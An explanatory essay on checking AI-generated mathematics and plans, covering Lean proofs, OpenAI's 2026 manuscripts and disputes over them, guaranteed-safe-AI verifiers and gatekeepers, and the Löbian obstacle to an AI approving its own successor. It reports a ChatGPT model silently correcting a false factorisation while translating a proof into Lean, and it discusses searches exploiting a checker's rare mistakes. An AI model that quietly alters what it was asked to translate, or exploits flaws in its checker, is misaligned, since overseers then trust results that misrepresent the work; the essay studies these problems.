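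NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim about one standard NP problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. If the disproof is right, finding a solution may take less time than most experts assumed, but it could still take vastly longer than checking one.

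There is rarely a short proof that a move in a game is good. To prove that a chess move forces mate, a player must answer every possible defence. If Black has 30 legal replies at each turn, proving a mate in three requires 900 lines of play, and a mate in ten requires about 20 trillion. AlphaGo's move 37 came with a favourable estimate but no proof, so the commentators could judge it only by analysing the position themselves.

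### Proofs that nobody foresaw

Formal proof is the best case for checking. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A searcher's written objective can be to produce a proof of a given statement that Lean accepts. The people running the search must also forbid extra axioms and the keyword "sorry", which lets a programmer leave a gap in a proof. If a proof passes and the kernel has no bug, the theorem is true, even if nobody foresaw the proof or understands it.

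Georgiev and colleagues combined search and proof to study Kakeya sets over finite fields. Arithmetic in a finite field with p elements, where p is prime, uses remainders after division by p. A point in three dimensions is a list of three such remainders, so there are p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be.

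The work went as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, wrote programs that build a Kakeya set for any suitable p. The evaluator scored each program on the average size of its sets for many large values of p.
2. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived a formula for the size of one promising family of sets and proved that the construction worked.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes.
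4. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, turned Deep Think's proof into a Lean proof.

One of the three-dimensional constructions works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. These 53 points contain a five-point line in each of the 31 possible directions, so the lines must overlap heavily.

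The last step worked only in three dimensions, where the proofs were long but fairly elementary and relied on facts already in Lean's library. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. An unforeseen solution can therefore be correct long before there is an easy way to confirm it.

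OpenAI has since faced this problem on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

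About 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

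Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news about errors and misconduct in research, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs.

Human readers can check proofs in place of Lean, but they are slow. A proof produced in three hours of computation can take an expert much longer to check. Some of the texts were also so badly written that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called them "AI slop" in remarks that Infobae translated into Spanish. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

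### Does the formal statement mean what people wanted?

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. For a Kakeya set, the statement should require, for each direction, a starting point from which *every* step along the line stays in the set. If someone wrote *some* step instead, a single point would qualify, because a step of length zero stays at that point. A search for the smallest set would then return one point instead of 53, along with a valid proof.

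Checking the statement usually takes far less reading than checking the proof, but it requires understanding all the definitions that the statement uses.

A separate problem arises when people treat a Lean proof as confirmation of a written one. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. They asked a ChatGPT model to translate the proof into Lean. The model silently replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

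They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to the written proof, bounding a certain function's derivatives requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code requires five more, so it is weaker. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in this part of the proof, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

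The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code doesn't show that OpenAI's theorem is false. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code solves the problem by a different route, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to use the intermediate results or learn from the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, even if it could solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop). This limits what a fully automatic translator can guarantee for all texts, but people can still settle what a particular theorem means.

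Experts can disagree about whether a formal proof matches the intended problem even when nobody disputes the proof itself. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Proving its existence is one part of a famous open problem, and a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to that problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied by 10 November, although they said of the 1,147-page written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

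Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence. Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations has a limit, without showing that the limit has the properties physicists need. Under the official problem description, which Woit quotes, weak existence doesn't count unless the proof also establishes such properties. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments mostly compare the Lean code with OpenAI's written claims.

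Woit's tone is hostile, but his objection rests on a published rule. Edward Witten, who helped write the description of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone", which is compatible with the objection. Running Lean again would not settle the dispute. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends that every AI-assisted result state what the evidence supports and name a stronger claim that the evidence does not support. Here, that would mean stating which kind of existence the model had proved and which it had not.

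### Guarantees about actions in the world

A plan for a robot or a power grid has effects outside mathematics, so to prove anything about it, engineers need a mathematical description of the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to do this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts:

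- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every effect that matters to the safety requirement and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- **A safety specification** states the property that the system must have.
- **A verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

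Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, and the specification requires it to stop before reaching a person 1.5 metres away. Its world model assumes a reaction time of at most 0.1 seconds and braking of at least 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance at speed v is

d = 0.1v + v² / (2 × 2)

At top speed, that comes to 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres, so the robot always stops in time. The guarantee covers every route the planner could choose, including routes nobody foresaw.

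Now suppose the floor is wet, and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2.2 metres to stop and hits the person. The proof was valid, but its assumption about the brakes was false. If the designers had allowed for wet floors, the verifier would have rejected any plan that approached people faster than about 1.6 metres per second. The robot would have been safer, but it would also have been slower, even on dry floors.

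Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can build such models for difficult tasks. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more detailed models and measurements than anyone has. It is easy to add a wet floor to a model, but hard to model accurately how a new drug will affect everyone who takes it.

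A world model that predicts well on average may not be enough to check a plan. For example, a model that is wrong only about wet floors could have an excellent average score in a warehouse that is nearly always dry. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone. Errors can enter through the sensors, the system's memory, the predicted dynamics, or the evaluation or execution of plans, and later updates to the model can preserve those errors.

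Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to describe the whole world. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and designers can use a range of possible models if they are unsure which is right. This reply is persuasive for the warehouse robot, whose designers need to know about its brakes but not the customers' tastes.

Engineers may also be able to learn a model from data and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models of this kind and cites earlier work in which researchers learned simplified models with measurable errors. Suppose that, whatever the system does, the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most δ. Its estimate of the probability of an accident over T steps is then wrong by at most Tδ. If δ = 0.001, the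 plan has 60 steps, and the model predicts a 1% probability of an accident, the true probability is at most 7%.

This calculation requires δ to be an upper limit on the error in every situation the plan could lead to. If engineers measured the error only during ordinary operation, a search could find a plan that leads to a situation they never measured. The paper presents verifiable learned models as a vision for future systems, so for now they are only a possible answer to the modelling objection.

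Specifying harm is just as difficult. "Stop before reaching the person" doesn't prevent the robot from dropping a box on them, and nobody knows how to define harm to cover everything people care about. A safety specification is a kind of written objective, so it can fail to capture what its designers intended. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying narrow properties, such as a maximum force or a safe range of voltages, but the guarantee then doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

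Dalrymple's ideas led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system to check the plans of a more capable AI in particular fields, such as running an electricity grid. ARIA appears to have changed course in late 2025, when it dropped a plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning part and put more emphasis on mathematical tools for modelling and verification. Guarantees for individual machines and programs are well established in engineering, but no general-purpose AI agent has a guarantee that covers everything it might do.

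### Approving a system without listing its actions

Checking every plan separately is slow, and sometimes nobody will be there to do it, so designers may want to approve a system once and then let it run. An AI system that builds its own successor would have to make a similar decision, and it couldn't list everything a more capable successor might do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then researchers at MIRI, called the reasoning needed to approve such a successor Vingean reflection.

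The natural argument for approving such a successor takes three steps:

1. The successor acts only after proving that the action is safe.
2. Everything the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore every action it takes is safe.

The argument doesn't mention any particular action, so it would also apply to actions nobody could have predicted. But if the original system and its successor use the same logical rules, the original can't prove step 2.

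The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any statement. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can also prove S.

If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, which is false. So if T is free of contradictions, it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

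Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences in a 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent design tiles if an agent built that way would approve a successor built the same way, so the design can repeat like tiles on a floor. They showed that a simple agent that acts only on proofs doesn't tile, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Such an agent may be able to prove that weaker axioms are reliable, and so approve a successor that uses them. But that successor can approve only agents with still weaker axioms, and after enough generations the axioms are too weak to be useful.

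People aren't limited in this way when they approve the first system. Mathematicians trust Lean, for example, although Lean can't prove from its own rules that it is free of contradictions. They can assume that its rules are sound, which is stronger than anything Lean can prove about itself. The obstacle arises when a system has to justify the same trust with its own proofs.

Some ways around this obstacle cause new problems. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button, and it can rely on its successor's reasoning without limit. It can decide not to press the button today because its successor will ensure that it happens later. Every successor can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. Researchers at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox.

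Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI solved a related problem in 2016 with a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it does more calculation. They proved that, in the long run, the method treats its own later estimates as reliable. Given that its later probability for a statement will be over 90%, its current probability for that statement is about 90% or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the method uses approximate probabilities and doesn't assume that everything it will ever prove is true.

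Logical induction is far too slow to use, and the guarantee is only that a reasoner can, in a useful sense, trust the beliefs of its later self. The tiling problem remains open for actions, because the guarantee doesn't establish when an agent should approve a successor that will act in the world.

A simpler solution is to require the successor to submit a proof for each action. The original system can check each proof without first proving that all proofs are trustworthy. Mathematicians do the same with AI-generated Lean proofs, checking each one instead of trying to certify the model that wrote it. The drawback is that the checker has to stay in place and the successor has to wait for it.

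### When checking fails

Some good plans cannot be proved to work. A negotiating strategy may work because of how the other side happens to react, and nobody can list all the possible reactions. If a gatekeeper accepts only plans with proofs, it will reject such plans even when they are safe. If it accepts good test results instead, its approval is only as reliable as the tests.

Checking also helps little when harm appears only after the plan is carried out. Suppose a system changes the recipe of a food that 1,000 new people try every day, and an unexpected side effect takes 90 days to appear. By then, 90,000 people have eaten it. A small trial would reduce the number, but only if the designers waited long enough for the effect to appear. Without a trial, they would have to predict the side effect, and checking was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

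A checker can also share the flaw that produced the plan. If the planner and the verifier use the same world model, which leaves out wet floors, the planner will propose driving fast on a wet floor and the verifier will approve. A separate team working from different data might notice the omission. In mathematics, it is similarly risky to let one model write the formal statement, the proof and the explanation of what the statement means.

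Even an independent checker becomes less reliable if the searcher can keep trying, because a long search can exploit the checker's rare mistakes just as it can exploit an evaluator's. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and investigating rejected plans before allowing another. A Lean proof of a carefully written statement doesn't need this protection, because a correct kernel won't accept a proof of something false, however many attempts the searcher makes.
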